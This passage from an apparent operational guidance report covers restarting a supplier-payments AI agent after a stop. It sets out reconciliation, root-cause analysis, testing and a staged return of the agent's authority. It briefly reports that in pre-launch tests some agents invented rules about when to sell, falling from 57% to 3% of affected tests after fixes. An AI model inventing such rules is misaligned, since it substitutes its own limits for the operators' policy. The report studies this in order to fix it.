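After a stop, staff will feel pressure to restart the agent quickly because suppliers are waiting. DX Research Group recommends requiring reconciliation, tests that cover earlier failures, and explicit reauthorisation before the agent restarts.

Before restarting the agent, staff must first reconcile its payments so that it has an accurate record of what it has paid. They use the bank's records to mark each payment as settled, failed or unknown. If they restarted the agent with 12 settled payments still listed as unpaid, it might try to pay them again, and only the idempotency keys would prevent duplicate payments.

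Staff then look for the cause, using the saved log and a copy of the agent's settings from the time of the fault. The cause may not be the model. In DX Research Group's tests before launch, some agents invented rules about when to sell, apparently because their software presented earlier reasoning as if it were policy, a fault that might have remained if the model had been replaced. A set of changes that included presenting that reasoning as background reduced the problem from 57% to 3% of the affected tests.

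Once staff have a fix, they should rerun the company's test cases with the incident added. They should also test what happens when the bank's reply is late, a tool is unavailable or the monitor fails. If they can't find the cause, they should keep the agent's authority reduced, however well it does in the tests.

The EU regulation requires firms to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it, and its introduction calls for those limits to be cautious and for closer monitoring at first. The example company could restore its agent's authority in the same way:

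| Stage | What the agent may do | Money sent in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose payments, which staff or older software make | None |
| Small payments | 5 an hour, up to $1,000 each, to verified suppliers | Up to $1,250 |
| Half volume | 25 an hour, averaging $5,000 | $31,250 |
| Normal running | 50 an hour, averaging $5,000 | $62,500 |

A manager who wasn't responsible for the repair should approve each move to the next stage. A week of small payments would produce only 200 results, enough to reveal a serious fault but too few to confirm an error rate of one in 2,000. The company still has to rely on its larger simulated tests to confirm that rate.

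Staff may also be tempted to raise the agent's daily cap to clear the backlog faster. If the agent was off for one day, $2 million of payments are overdue when it returns to normal running. The cap of $2.5 million leaves room for only $500,000 a day beyond the usual payments, so the agent would need four days to catch up. Raising the cap would give the agent more authority than it had before the fault, just after it had failed. Staff could instead pay the most urgent invoices through the older rule-based system.
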